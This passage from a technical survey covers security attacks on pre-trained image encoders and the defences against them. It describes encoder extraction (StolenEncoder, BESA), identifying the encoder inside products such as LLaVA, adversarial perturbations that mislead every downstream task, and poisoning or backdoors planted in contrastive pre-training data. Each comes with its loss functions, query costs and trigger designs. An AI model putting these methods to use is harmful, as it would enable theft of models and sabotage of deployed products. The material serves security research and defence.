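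**Access control** also leaves the encoder unchanged. The photo library can return pictures instead of embeddings, limit which employees can read the index, and delete embeddings when it deletes pictures. Encryption and access control are the most sensible starting point for stored embeddings because neither requires guessing the downstream tasks. However, each customer has to implement them, and neither can remove what a published encoder has memorised from its pre-training data.

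## Copying or identifying the encoder

Suppose the company in the running example offers its next encoder only as a service. A client can still try to train a copy that behaves like the encoder, or work out the settings the company used in training. Someone who uses only a finished product, such as the carmaker's sign reader, can try to find out which known encoder is inside it.

According to *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025), people copy an encoder mainly to avoid the service's fees or to sell a competing service. The provider bears most of the resulting losses. But a copy can also help an attacker prepare attacks on the provider's customers, because it gives the attacker white-box access to a model similar to the encoder those customers use.

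### Why embeddings reveal more than labels

A classifier that assigns each picture of a sign to one of 43 classes reveals at most $\log_2 43 \approx 5.4$ bits about that picture. An embedding of 2,048 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 32,768 bits. Much of that is redundant, but someone training a copy of the encoder can use every number as a target.

In *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) pre-trained a SimCLR encoder on CIFAR10, then copied it once from its embeddings and once from the labels of a classifier built on it. With a new head on each copy, the embedding copy was 75.5% accurate on CIFAR10 and the label copy 66.9%. On photographs of house numbers, the two copies were 69.6% and 38.1% accurate. The labels covered only animals and vehicles, so predicting them required little that would help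 with digits. Copying from embeddings therefore gives a thief an encoder that is useful for tasks they haven't yet chosen.

### How StolenEncoder works

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, start from a modest set $D$ of the attacker's own unlabelled pictures. The attacker sends each picture to the service once and stores the embedding. A new network $f_s$ then learns to reproduce the embeddings of the target encoder $f_t$ by minimising

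$$L_1 = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d\big(f_t(x), f_s(x)\big),$$

where $d$ is the straight-line distance between two embeddings.

With so few pictures, the new network matches the target on those pictures but not on others. The usual remedy is to also train on altered copies, such as flipped or recoloured ones, but the attacker would then need the target's embedding of every altered copy. With 2,500 pictures and 100 passes through them, this would take 252,500 queries instead of 2,500.

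Contrastive training provides a shortcut, because it makes the target insensitive to an alteration $A$, so that $f_t(A(x)) \approx f_t(x)$. The attacker can therefore reuse the stored embedding of the original:

$$L_2 = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d\big(f_t(x), f_s(A(x))\big).$$

StolenEncoder minimises $L_1 + \lambda L_2$, where $\lambda$ weights the second term, and needs no further queries. The encoder's insensitivity, which makes it useful to customers, also reduces the number of queries needed to copy it.

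The table compares four ways of using 2,500 images to obtain an encoder. The target encoder was trained on CIFAR10, and the accuracy is for a German traffic sign classifier.

| Method | Queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-train an encoder on the pictures with SimCLR | 0 | 71.4% |
| Match embeddings without altered copies | 2,500 | 51.5% |
| Match embeddings and query every altered copy | 252,500 | 79.1% |
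| StolenEncoder | 2,500 | 79.2% |

The target scored 80.7%. The attacker didn't know its design and used pictures from a different collection, which made almost no difference to the result. But the attacker could have reached 71.4% without copying anything (first row), so copying added about eight percentage points on this task.

### Copying real encoders

Liu and colleagues also copied OpenAI's CLIP image encoder. Its weights are public, so an attacker would not need to steal it, but the experiment shows how the method works on a large model. The copy took 113,000 images and 54 hours on one graphics processor, whereas OpenAI used 400 million image-text pairs and about 256,000 processor-hours to train CLIP. On four tasks, classifiers built on the copy had at least 93% of the accuracy of those built on CLIP. For traffic signs, accuracy was 80.5% with CLIP and 74.5% with the copy.

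Their other target was a paid service from Clarifai, which charged $3.20 per 1,000 queries. A copy made with 5,000 queries cost $16 and kept at least 95% of the original's accuracy. Liu and colleagues compare the $16 with $931.60, which was the price of embedding the 291,128 pictures in their four test tasks, not the cost of pre-training. A customer could therefore quickly recover the cost of making a copy.

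The four tasks involved fairly simple pictures of handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. Dziedzic and colleagues used 250,000 queries and a different matching loss to copy an encoder trained on ImageNet. On clothing the copy was 90.2% accurate and the original 91.9%, but on CIFAR-100, a harder task with a hundred classes of object, the copy reached only 57.0% and the original 71.5%. A customer who needs fine distinctions would still have a reason to pay for the original.

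Commercial text encoders can be copied too. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Tamber and colleagues that copied them into local BERT-based models with most of their search quality intact.

### What stays secret after a copy

StolenEncoder copies the behavior of the company's encoder without recovering its parameters, although Jia and colleagues call this problem parameter stealing. The copy has different weights and can have a different number of layers, but it is enough for anyone who only wants the embeddings.

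Attackers can recover small parts of some models exactly. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of OpenAI production language models for under $20, and that Finlayson and colleagues inferred a language model's internal width from its outputs. Width is a *hyperparameter*, a choice the developer makes before training. Every reply from an encoder service reveals the length of its embeddings, but not the learning rate or image alterations used in training.

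Research on stealing such settings began with simpler models. If training minimises a loss $L(w)$ plus a penalty $\lambda R(w)$ on the weights $w$, the slope is zero at the minimum:

$$\nabla L(w) + \lambda \nabla R(w) = 0.$$

Wang and Gong showed in 2018 that someone with the weights and the training data can solve for the hyperparameter $\lambda$. A client of an encoder service has neither, and the method assumes that training reached an exact minimum, which is rare for large networks. The client might still guess which image alterations were used in training by testing which changes leave an embedding almost the same. The results would suggest an answer but not prove it, since an encoder can become insensitive to changes that its developers never applied. The company could lose customers to a copy of its encoder even if most of the training recipe stayed secret.

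### Identifying the encoder inside a product

A user of the carmaker's sign reader sees only labels. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, showed that labels can be enough to pick out the encoder from a list of candidates. They rely on the fact that two inputs with the same embedding get the same answer from every head:

1. The attacker chooses ten ordinary photographs.
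2. For each candidate encoder and each photograph, the attacker starts from random noise and adjusts it until the candidate gives it nearly the same embedding as the photograph. Five repetitions give 50 artificial images per candidate.
3. The attacker sends the photographs and the artificial images to the product.
4. Each candidate's score is the share of its 50 images that get the same answer as the matching photograph. If exactly one score is far above the average, the attacker concludes that the product uses that candidate.

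The artificial images should work only with the encoder they were made for, because another encoder would give them quite different embeddings. "Far above" means more than 1.7 standard deviations.

Fu and colleagues built 18 classifiers by combining six frozen encoders with three tasks. They identified the encoder in 16 of them and reached no conclusion on the other two. They also tested LLaVA-1.5, a language model that accepts images, and correctly identified its encoder from seven CLIP-style candidates. Since LLaVA doesn't return labels, they asked it to rate how similar two pictures were.

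Some of the 16 successes rest on little evidence. For a food classifier built on CLIP, only one of CLIP's 50 images matched, and none of the other candidates' images did. When five of six scores are zero, any positive sixth score lies $5/\sqrt{6} = 2.04$ standard deviations above the average, so one chance match is enough for the attack to name an encoder. Two other food classifiers gave two and three matches. Fu and colleagues retrained every head five times, and the attack never named a wrong encoder. But when they removed the true encoder from the candidate list, the attack named a wrong one in one of six tests. Its answer is therefore a strong hint, not proof, for an attacker who doesn't know whether the list is complete.

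Preparing the images took about a million queries per candidate, which Fu and colleagues priced at no more than $100. If a candidate's weights are public, the attacker can prepare the images on their own computer. The sign reader receives only 310 pictures for six candidates, so limiting queries to it would hardly help.

Once attackers know the encoder, they can copy the product by obtaining the same encoder and training only a head. Fu and colleagues sent 50,000 pictures to a classifier that was 91.9% accurate and trained copies on the labels it returned. A copy with the right encoder was 89.4% accurate, while one with a different encoder was 72.9% accurate and a network trained from scratch was 15.8% accurate. Attackers can also exploit any known weakness in that encoder. Fu and colleagues made harmless-looking images that led LLaVA to give false medical information.

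The carmaker's frozen encoder is probably easier to identify than the hospital's fine-tuned one, because fine-tuning may stop the prepared images from matching the photographs. The tests on the 18 classifiers did not cover this.

The photo library returns pictures instead of labels, but these can identify an encoder too. Raelijohn and colleagues demonstrated this with text search over public documents. The attacker runs a query on the real system and on a local copy of the collection with each candidate encoder, then compares the two sets of results:

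$$J = \frac{|S_{\text{real}} \cap S_{\text{candidate}}|}{|S_{\text{real}} \cup S_{\text{candidate}}|}.$$

If two sets of three documents have two documents in common, $J = 2/4 = 0.5$. The right encoder should give $J = 1$ every time, so a single lower value rules a candidate out. In a test with 13 encoders, 1,249 of 7,433 generated questions could separate them all, and so could meaningless strings of letters.

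Hiding results with a similarity below 0.5 stopped the meaningless strings but left 580 useful questions. Raising the threshold to 0.75 left only eight useful questions, but it also cut the share of relevant documents that one common encoder found from 97% to 39%. Knowing the encoder also helps a thief turn stolen embeddings back into text. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) studies this risk on commercial services.

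### Degrading the embeddings

Dziedzic and colleagues argued in 2022 that encoders are harder to defend than classifiers because their outputs contain more information and the provider doesn't know its customers' labels or tasks. For example, pictures of cats would be suspicious queries to a sign-reading service but could be legitimate queries to an encoder.

The simplest defence is to make every embedding less precise, but this can hurt customers more than thieves. In one test by Liu and colleagues, rounding each number in the embeddings to one decimal place lowered customers' accuracy on traffic signs from 79.7% to 70.1%. The stolen copy's accuracy rose slightly, from 78.1% to 78.7%, probably because rounding errors average out over many pictures and the copy's own embeddings aren't rounded. Strong, carefully designed noise cut the copy's accuracy to 42.1%, but it also cut the customers'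 to 49.5%.

An attacker can also try to recover clean embeddings from those a defence has disturbed. In *BESA*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) train many encoders and apply known defences to them. They then train small classifiers to recognise each defence, and a generative network to turn disturbed embeddings back into clean ones. The attacker passes the service's embeddings through this network before using them to train the copy. The table shows the accuracy of StolenEncoder copies when the service adds random noise.

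| Pictures | StolenEncoder alone | With BESA |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 83.6% | 97.2% |
| Clothing | 84.0% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR10 | 62.3% | 78.6% |
| House numbers | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 68.1% | 75.7% |

The largest gain in any test was 24.6 points, for a simpler attack on handwritten digits when both rounding and noise were applied. Against defences that BESA hadn't trained on, gains were between 3 and 18 points. These results are somewhat surprising, because separately trained encoders arrange their embeddings differently and the repair network learns only from the attacker's own encoders. Training the network took between four and nine hours, and the attacker can reuse it on other services.

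B4B, which Dubiński and colleagues introduced in 2023, degrades embeddings only for suspicious clients. As Ren and colleagues explain, a thief's queries cover much more of the embedding space than those of a customer with one task. B4B tracks each client's coverage and adds more noise as it grows. It also transforms the embeddings differently for each account, so a thief can't simply combine results from several accounts.

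This partly answers the 2022 argument, because the provider doesn't have to know a customer's task as long as the task is narrow. A customer that sends only images of road signs would get nearly clean embeddings, but so would someone copying the encoder only for road signs. The photo library would look like a thief because it sends pictures of weddings, dogs and mountains. BESA's tests used noise of a fixed strength, so they don't show whether an attacker could also remove noise that grows with coverage.

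### Limiting and watching queries

A cap on queries can't easily block theft without also blocking legitimate customers, because copying an encoder can take fewer queries than using it. Liu and colleagues needed 5,000 queries to copy Clarifai's encoder, but 291,128 to use it legitimately for four tasks.

Providers can look for suspicious patterns instead. Dziedzic and colleagues found that a provider can often detect a client who sends two altered copies of the same picture. StolenEncoder avoids this detection because it sends each picture only once. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats language model theft as a traffic-monitoring problem, in which each query looks plausible but weak signals add up over many requests. The same approach could help encoder services, although their legitimate traffic also varies widely.

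*Proof of work* makes a client solve a computational puzzle before receiving each answer, with harder puzzles for clients who seem to be extracting too much information. Existing versions estimate how much a client has extracted from a classifier's probabilities, which an encoder doesn't produce. Giving every client a small puzzle would slow large-scale copying, but would barely delay a thief who needs only 5,000 answers.

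### Proving that a copy is stolen

Dziedzic and colleagues considered ownership tests the most promising defence. Their *watermark* trains the encoder so that a small secret classifier can tell from an embedding whether a picture was rotated by less or more than 180 degrees. Copies made with 10,000 queries inherited enough of this property for a statistical test to identify them, while the classifier did no better than chance on an independently trained encoder. The company has to add the watermark during training, so protecting an existing encoder requires retraining it. A thief might defeat the test by reordering the numbers in every embedding. Heads trained on the reordered embeddings would work just as well, but the secret classifier was trained on the original order.

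SSLGuard, a watermark from 2022, trains the encoder so that a secret decoder turns its embeddings of certain secret inputs into a secret vector. It is meant to survive copying, fine-tuning and the removal of some weights. To check a suspected copy, the owner needs its embeddings. SSL-WM, from 2024, also works when the thief offers only a finished classifier. It makes the encoder give marked inputs similar embeddings, so almost any classifier built on the encoder will tend to put them in the same class.

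A watermark that uses marked inputs to trigger unusual behaviour works the same way as a backdoor. Backdoor removal tools may therefore erase it, and detection tools may flag an honest company's encoder. Anyone who learns the mark could use it to cause errors in customers' products. A copy made using ordinary pictures may also lack the watermark, because those pictures don't carry the mark and so the copy doesn't learn to respond to it. *From Essence to Defense* (2025) cites two watermarks for text services that are built as backdoors, and WET, which instead applies a secret linear transformation to the embeddings.

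*Dataset inference* tests for copying without a watermark. The owner checks whether the suspected copy responds differently to the original encoder's private training data than to new data, since traces of the training data can pass from an encoder to its copy. The first attempt by Dziedzic and colleagues gave only a weak signal, probably because encoders overfit less than classifiers. Later in 2022, Dziedzic and others proposed fitting a statistical model to the suspect's embeddings and checking whether private training images fit this model better than unseen ones.

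This test works on encoders that are already in use, and the thief has no trigger to find and remove. But it relies on the same kind of trace as membership inference, so pre-training with differential privacy would weaken it. It also requires training data that nobody else has used. If the company trained on public web images, a competitor could legitimately have trained on the same ones, and a positive result would show shared data rather than theft.

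The company can also keep a record of how its encoder's weights changed during training, called a *proof of learning*. Dziedzic and colleagues say that encoder owners can use this method unchanged. An honest competitor should be able to produce a similar record, while a thief's record would show a network learning to match someone else's embeddings.

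## Altered inputs that mislead every task

Someone who has downloaded, copied or identified the encoder inside a product can use it for *evasion*, which means altering an input so that the product gets it wrong. Researchers call the altered input an *adversarial example*. An attacker targeting an ordinary image classifier can adjust the pixels until a wrong label scores higher than the right one. But an attacker who has only the encoder sees no labels or scores, and may not know whether the product reads road signs or X-rays.

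An attacker can mislead a head by targeting only the embedding, because the embedding is the head's only input. The carmaker's head has learned which region of the embedding space contains stop signs. If a faint change to the pixels moves a stop sign's embedding well outside that region, the head will probably misclassify the sign.

Moving the embedding a long way doesn't guarantee success, though. Suppose a linear head chooses between "stop" and "yield" by checking whether $w \cdot v$ is positive, where $v$ is the embedding and $w$ the head's weights. A shift $u$ changes this number by $w \cdot u$, so a shift at right angles to $w$ has no effect, however long it is. The same shift may mislead a head with a different $w$. Only experiments can show how often a large shift misleads heads the attacker has never seen.

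The method of attack also depends on whether the attacker has the picture in advance. Someone who uploads a picture to the photo library can compute a change for that one picture, but someone who puts a sticker on a road sign doesn't know exactly what the camera will record and needs a *universal perturbation*, a single pattern that works on most pictures. A backdoor's trigger also works on many pictures, but only after someone has tampered with the encoder. An *untargeted* attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a *targeted* attack must produce the answer the attacker chose. Attackers can also craft inputs that slow a model down instead of misleading it.

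### One pattern for every picture

*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvEncoder, an untargeted attack that uses one pattern for all pictures and all tasks. The attacker needs the encoder and a collection of pictures, which can be unrelated to both the pre-training data and the downstream task. The attacker trains a second network, the generator, to produce a small pattern that, when added to the collected pictures, pushes each picture's embedding away from that of the original and changes the picture's fine texture. Zhou and colleagues added the texture goal because an embedding can move a long way and still stay in the region of its own class.

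The tests used two kinds of pattern, either faint noise over the whole picture, limited to 10/255 of the range of pixel values, or a visible patch covering 3% of the picture in the bottom right corner. The table shows the range of results across fourteen encoders, each pre-trained on ImageNet with a different method, when the attacker had only CIFAR10 pictures.

| Downstream task | Clean accuracy | Success rate of noise | Success rate of patch |
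|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (10 classes) | 69–74% | 70–90% | 88–92% |
| STL10 (10 classes) | 61–66% | 45–68% | 82–92% |
| German traffic signs (43 classes) | 88–96% | 64–82% | 91–99% |
| Part of ImageNet (100 classes) | 38–57% | 66–84% | 98–99% |

The patch seems to override the rest of the picture almost completely. A classifier that gave every picture the same label would be wrong about 90% of the time with ten equally common classes and 99% of the time with a hundred, and the patch causes error rates close to both figures. Zhou and colleagues also found that altered pictures cluster together in the embedding space, away from ordinary ones.

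The traffic-sign results are the most worrying because those classifiers were accurate before the attack. They suggest a risk for the carmaker but don't prove it, because Zhou and colleagues inserted the patch digitally at the same place in every picture, whereas a camera would capture a real sticker at changing sizes, angles and light levels.

With an encoder trained by the Barlow Twins method, a standard score for the quality of traffic-sign image search also fell, from 93.9% to 42.8% with noise and to 11.6% with the patch.

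A builder can't reliably avoid the problem by choosing an encoder with a particular training method. The SupCon encoder was the most vulnerable to noise among those pre-trained on CIFAR10, with an average attack success rate of 88.4%, but the least vulnerable among those pre-trained on ImageNet, at 66.9%.

For each of the four tasks, Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of an encoder pre-trained with MoCo v2+, and they report that the attack remained highly effective. This suggests that full fine-tuning is not a reliable defence, although the test covered only one pre-training method.

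### Choosing the wrong answer

A targeted attack seems to require knowledge of the labels. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, avoid this by choosing a target picture instead of a target label. They train a generator to alter any picture $x$ so that its embedding approaches that of the target picture $x_t$. Training minimises

$$2\,\|f(x') - f(x_t)\| + \|x' - x\|,$$

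where $f$ is the encoder and $x'$ the altered picture. The first term brings the embeddings together and the second keeps the alteration small. Since pictures with matching embeddings get the same answer from every head, an attacker who picks a photograph of a speed-limit sign as the target can expect the carmaker's product to read altered stop signs as speed limits, without ever having seen its head.

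Lei and colleagues tested ten small encoders, all pre-trained on CIFAR10. The table shows the average share of altered pictures that received the target's label, for each dataset the attacker used to train the generator.

| Attacker's pictures | CIFAR10 task | STL10 task | Animals-10 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 100.0% | 93.4% | 60.8% |
| STL10 | 99.3% | 94.8% | 88.6% |
| Animals-10 | 99.4% | 95.4% | 97.7% |

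The lowest average, 60.8%, comes from rates that range from 21.2% to 98.3% across the ten encoders. The attack thus works best when the attacker can guess what kind of pictures the product will receive. The rates also include pictures that already belonged to the target's class, about a tenth of the total on CIFAR10 and STL10. Lei and colleagues don't give the numerical limit they placed on the alterations, so it is unclear whether the alterations are fainter than the noise in the 2023 experiments.

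The attack depends on the generator making different noise for each picture. When Lei and colleagues used one shared pattern instead, average success over seven encoders fell from almost 100% to 34.9% on CIFAR10, 76.1% on STL10 and 9.1% on Animals-10. Forcing a chosen wrong answer is therefore much easier for an attacker who uploads files than for one who must prepare a single sticker for every view of a sign.

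They also attacked six encoders after full fine-tuning on STL10. Success stayed above 97% for five of them and ranged from 70.7% to 97.1% for the sixth, depending on the attacker's pictures. They attribute this to fine-tuning having hardly changed the encoders' weights. That is plausible, but STL10 shows much the same animals and vehicles as CIFAR10, so the encoders needed little adjustment. A hospital that adapts a web-trained encoder to X-rays may change it far more, and these results don't show whether the attack would still work.

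The attack sometimes works on encoders it wasn't made for. A generator trained against a SimCLR encoder succeeded on 99.9% of pictures with a SwAV encoder but only 19.6% with a VIbCReg encoder. All these encoders had the same design and pre-training data, which probably helped the attack transfer. Switching encoders after an attack may therefore not stop it.

### Products that contain CLIP

Larger encoders are also vulnerable. Lei and colleagues attacked a CLIP image encoder in nine combinations of the attacker's pictures and the downstream task. At least 97% of altered pictures received the target's label in eight of the combinations, and 67.7% did in the ninth.

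A language model that accepts images is in effect another head on the encoder. Many such models, however, receive a separate embedding for each patch of the image instead of one embedding for the whole. If an attacker matches only the overall embedding, the patch embeddings may still encode what the image really shows. The attacker would have to match every embedding the language model receives to be certain of misleading it.

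Partial disturbance can still do a lot of damage. The attacks on complete models in *VEAttack* and by Fu and colleagues, described earlier, show that a large language model doesn't reliably correct its encoder's errors.

### Training the encoder to resist

*Adversarial training* exposes a network to adversarial examples while it learns. For a self-supervised encoder, the task is a *min-max problem*:

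$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f(x_1 + \delta),\, f(x_2)\big) \right]$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two altered copies of one picture, such as two crops, and $\ell$ is a contrastive loss. The inner maximisation is a search for the small change $\delta$ that most disrupts the match between the copies. The outer minimisation adjusts the encoder to match them despite this change. Robust Contrastive Learning (RoCL), a method from 2020, works this way and finds $\delta$ by repeatedly changing the pixel values in the direction that raises the loss, trimming $\delta$ whenever it exceeds the limit $\epsilon$.

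Each step of this search takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so a ten-step search multiplies the computation needed for training by roughly eleven. One CLIP model that took 18 days to train would then take more than six months.

Fine-tuning an existing encoder takes much less computation. FARE, the hardened version of CLIP used in *VEAttack*, starts from the original encoder $f_0$ and solves

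$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \|f(x + \delta) - f_0(x)\|^2 \right].$$

The new encoder learns to give an attacked picture the embedding that the original encoder gave its clean version. The training needs no labels, and because the embeddings of clean pictures stay close to the old ones, builders can try the new encoder with their existing heads or language models.

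Adversarial training mainly protects against the kind of input change used during training. When Zhou and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained SimCLR encoder, their faint noise worked slightly less well until they made it stronger, and their patch worked as well as it had without adversarial training.

### A defence that adds more encoders

Making an encoder resistant to altered inputs usually lowers its accuracy on clean ones. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, designed a system called ZePAD to avoid this loss. The builder fine-tunes two public encoders on adversarial examples, then trains a third encoder on clean local pictures only. Each encoder gets its own head, and the system averages the three answers, giving more weight to the more confident ones. A head that is 90% sure counts about six times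 as much as one that is 50% sure. The local encoder should be more confident on clean pictures, and the other two on attacked ones.

The table compares defences for a SimCLR encoder pre-trained on ImageNet, with STL10 as the downstream task. *Robust accuracy* is accuracy on attacked pictures, here altered with AdvEncoder's noise. PGD-AT, MART and TRADES are forms of adversarial training developed for classifiers, and Gen-AF is a fine-tuning method for pre-trained encoders.

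| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 46.2% |
| PGD-AT | 22.2% | 19.0% |
| MART | 42.8% | 42.4% |
| TRADES | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| Gen-AF | 68.7% | 62.3% |
| ZePAD | 82.1% | 73.3% |

ZePAD has the best figures in both columns, but some of its competitors look badly tuned. With PGD-AT, for example, the classifier did worse on clean images than the undefended classifier did under attack.

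The size of the clean-accuracy gains is also doubtful. For traffic signs, the ZePAD paper reports a clean accuracy of 69.4% for an undefended SimCLR encoder pre-trained on ImageNet and 95.0% for ZePAD. Zhou and colleagues had reached 93.7% with an undefended encoder of the same design from the same software library, so most of the 26-point gain may come from a weak baseline. ZePAD can also reduce clean accuracy. In tests on CIFAR10 where the attacker knew both public encoders, average clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 92.9%, while robust accuracy rose from 14.2% to 80.1%.

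In one experiment with a DINO encoder and Animals-10, robust accuracy was 35.5% without a defence, 59.4% with three encoders but no adversarial fine-tuning, and 74.7% with the full system. More than half of the gain came from combining encoders. This fits the single-point-of-failure argument, because noise prepared for one encoder has less effect on a product that also uses two others. The defence requires running three encoders on every picture.

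The builder can tune the encoders once and reuse them for other tasks, but the defence is then less effective on those tasks. With encoders pre-trained on CIFAR10, ZePAD averaged 74.9% robust accuracy on traffic signs after tuning on signs, but 55.0% after tuning on CIFAR10. Stronger noise also weakens the defence. On CIFAR10, average robust accuracy across five encoders fell from 79.5% to 57.8% when the noise limit rose from 10/255 to 16/255.

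All these figures come from tests in which the attackers prepared their noise against public encoders. An attacker who also obtained the tuned encoders could search for pictures that mislead all three at once, and robust accuracy would probably be lower.

### Guarantees that pass through a shared encoder

A *certificate* avoids this uncertainty by proving that no change below a certain size can alter an answer, whatever attack produced it. Randomized smoothing, described earlier, does this by classifying many noisy copies of the picture. In another approach, the head's owner proves that the head's decision holds for every embedding shift smaller than $R$, and the encoder's provider proves that no input change smaller than $r$ can shift the embedding by $R$ or more. Together, these prove that the decision holds for every input change smaller than $r$.

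For a linear head, the first part takes one line. Suppose the head gives "stop" a score 0.6 higher than "yield", and let $w_s$ and $w_y$ be the weights for the two labels. An embedding shift $u$ changes this margin by $(w_s - w_y)\cdot u$, which can't exceed $\|w_s - w_y\|\,\|u\|$ in size. If the weight difference has length 2, the decision holds for any shift shorter than

$$R = \frac{0.6}{2} = 0.3.$$

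With more than two labels, the builder computes $R$ for each rival of the winning label and keeps the smallest value.

The second part depends only on the encoder. If it stretches distances at most tenfold, an input change of length $\|\delta\|$ shifts the embedding by at most $10\|\delta\|$. The decision is then safe for every change shorter than

$$r = \frac{0.3}{10} = 0.03.$$

Lengths here are straight-line distances, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of length 0.03 spread evenly over them alters each by about a fiftieth of one step on the usual 255-step scale. To get a useful certificate, the builder needs a wider margin or an encoder that stretches distances less. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, so the answer may still be wrong.

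A client of an encoder service can compute $R$ but not $r$, because it can't see the encoder's weights. *REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) proposes that the provider offer a second kind of query, in which the client sends a picture and its $R$ and the service returns $r$. The service tries a value of $r$, computes an upper limit on how far changes of that size could shift the picture's embedding, and raises or lowers $r$ depending on how that limit compares with $R$. In the paper's experiments, this method took two queries and about one second of server time per picture, while smoothing through an ordinary service took 100,000 queries and over 70 seconds.

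Qu and colleagues also changed the pre-training to limit how much the encoder can stretch the distance between two inputs. An encoder is a chain of layers, so it can't stretch a distance by more than the product of the layers' maximum stretches. For example, four layers that each at most double distances can together stretch a distance at most sixteenfold. Qu and colleagues added this product to the training loss as a penalty. The table shows the resulting average certified radius for encoders pre-trained on Tiny-ImageNet, with smoothing applied to the embeddings.

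| Pre-training method | CIFAR10 | House numbers | STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| RoCL | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| MoCo with the stretch penalty | 0.171 | 0.275 | 0.143 |

RoCL hardly improved the certificates. It trains an encoder to withstand the changes its search finds, which does little to lower the provable limit.

Even the best average radius, 0.275, is small compared with real attacks. On the 32-by-32-pixel pictures in these tests, noise that changes every value by 10/255 has a length of about 2.2, eight times that radius. A stronger penalty also lowered the encoder's accuracy on clean pictures. The encoder had only five layers with weights. Larger encoders have many more, and each extra layer tends to loosen the provable limit.

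If a provider publishes its encoder's weights, the carmaker can compute a limit itself. The provider of a service can keep the weights secret, but must either publish one maximum stretch that holds for all inputs or answer queries about individual pictures. The value has to cover any resizing that the service does before the encoder runs, and it has to refer to a fixed version of the encoder, because a certificate lapses when the provider changes the model. Answering queries about individual pictures doesn't seem to help thieves much. In one test by Qu and colleagues, classifiers built on a stolen copy were 62.3% accurate without the extra information and at most 63.4% with it.

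The client has to trust the provider's figure for the maximum stretch. The photo library could discover that the figure was too low by comparing the embeddings of similar pictures, but no number of comparisons could prove it correct. The hospital's fine-tuning changes the layers, so any published figure no longer applies to its copy. The hospital has the weights, so it can compute a new figure, and it can also add the stretch penalty to its own fine-tuning.

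## Poisoning the pre-training data

An attacker can target an encoder before it is finished through *data poisoning*, which means planting harmful items in the data a model learns from. The attacker considered here has the least access and can only place material on the web and hope that the company collects it.

In *targeted poisoning*, the attacker picks one input in advance, such as a photograph of a particular person, and tries to make products built on the encoder give a chosen wrong answer for it. Nobody has to alter the photograph later. A backdoor needs a trigger in the input, such as a sticker on a road sign, but it works on signs the attacker has never seen. It usually takes more poisoned items than targeted poisoning.

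### Misleading an encoder that has no labels

Attackers can poison a labelled dataset by falsifying its labels, such as by marking a picture of a stop sign as "speed limit". In unlabelled data, they instead falsify the relations an encoder learns from. CLIP learns that a picture belongs with its caption, and SimCLR learns that two altered copies of a picture belong together.

With captioned pictures, the attacker can write false captions. Carlini and Terzis (2021) point out in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that training can bring a picture and a false caption together by moving the embedding of either one, and that the attacker gains only if the picture's embedding moves. They therefore paired the target picture with many different captions that mention the wanted class, because training can more easily move one picture's embedding than the embeddings of all those captions.

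When the training images have no captions, the attacker can combine two pictures into one image. *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) joins the target picture, such as a stop sign, with a picture of the class the attacker wants it mistaken for, such as a speed-limit sign. Random cropping will sometimes produce one crop that shows mostly the stop sign and another that shows mostly the speed-limit sign. The contrastive loss then pulls their embeddings together, as it would for any two crops of the same image.

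To plant a backdoor in unlabelled pictures, the attacker adds the trigger to genuine pictures of the target class and to nothing else. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, explain why this works with a simplified model. Suppose the embedding of a picture $x$ with trigger $r$ is a mixture, $(1-\alpha)f(x) + \alpha f(r)$. If $x^+$ and $r^+$ are the picture and trigger in the second altered copy, the similarity between the two copies is

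$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)\cdot f(r^+) + f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\big].$$

Training raises this sum, which it can do by matching the picture with itself (first term), matching the trigger with itself (second term), or moving the trigger's embedding towards the picture's (third term). With $\alpha = 0.3$, the first two terms have weights of 0.49 and 0.09, and each similarity in the third has a weight of 0.21. The trigger's embedding therefore ends up near the target class, even without labels. Real encoders mix embeddings this way only approximately.

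The second term also implies that the trigger must survive cropping and recolouring in both copies. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) tested something close to this in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, using a small square patch as the trigger. When the patch could appear in only one of the two copies, the average number of pictures it misdirected fell from 461 to 52. CTRL, the attack by Li and colleagues, covers the whole picture with a repeating pattern that cropping can't remove and people can hardly see.

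### How many poisoned items the attacks needed

The table gives the main results. For attacks on one chosen picture, the success rate is the share of trials in which that picture got the label the attacker wanted. For backdoors, it is usually the share of pictures with the trigger that were given that label.

| Attack | Aim | Pre-training data | Poisoned items | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
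| Carlini and Terzis | One chosen picture | 3 million captioned pictures | 3 | 40% |
| Carlini and Terzis | One chosen picture | 15 million captioned pictures | 15 | 20% |
| Carlini and Terzis | Backdoor | 3 million captioned pictures | 300 | 50% |
| Liu and colleagues | One chosen picture | CIFAR10 (50,000 pictures) | 500 | 50–90% |
| Liu and colleagues | One chosen picture | Tiny-ImageNet (100,000 pictures) | 1,000 | 40–100% |
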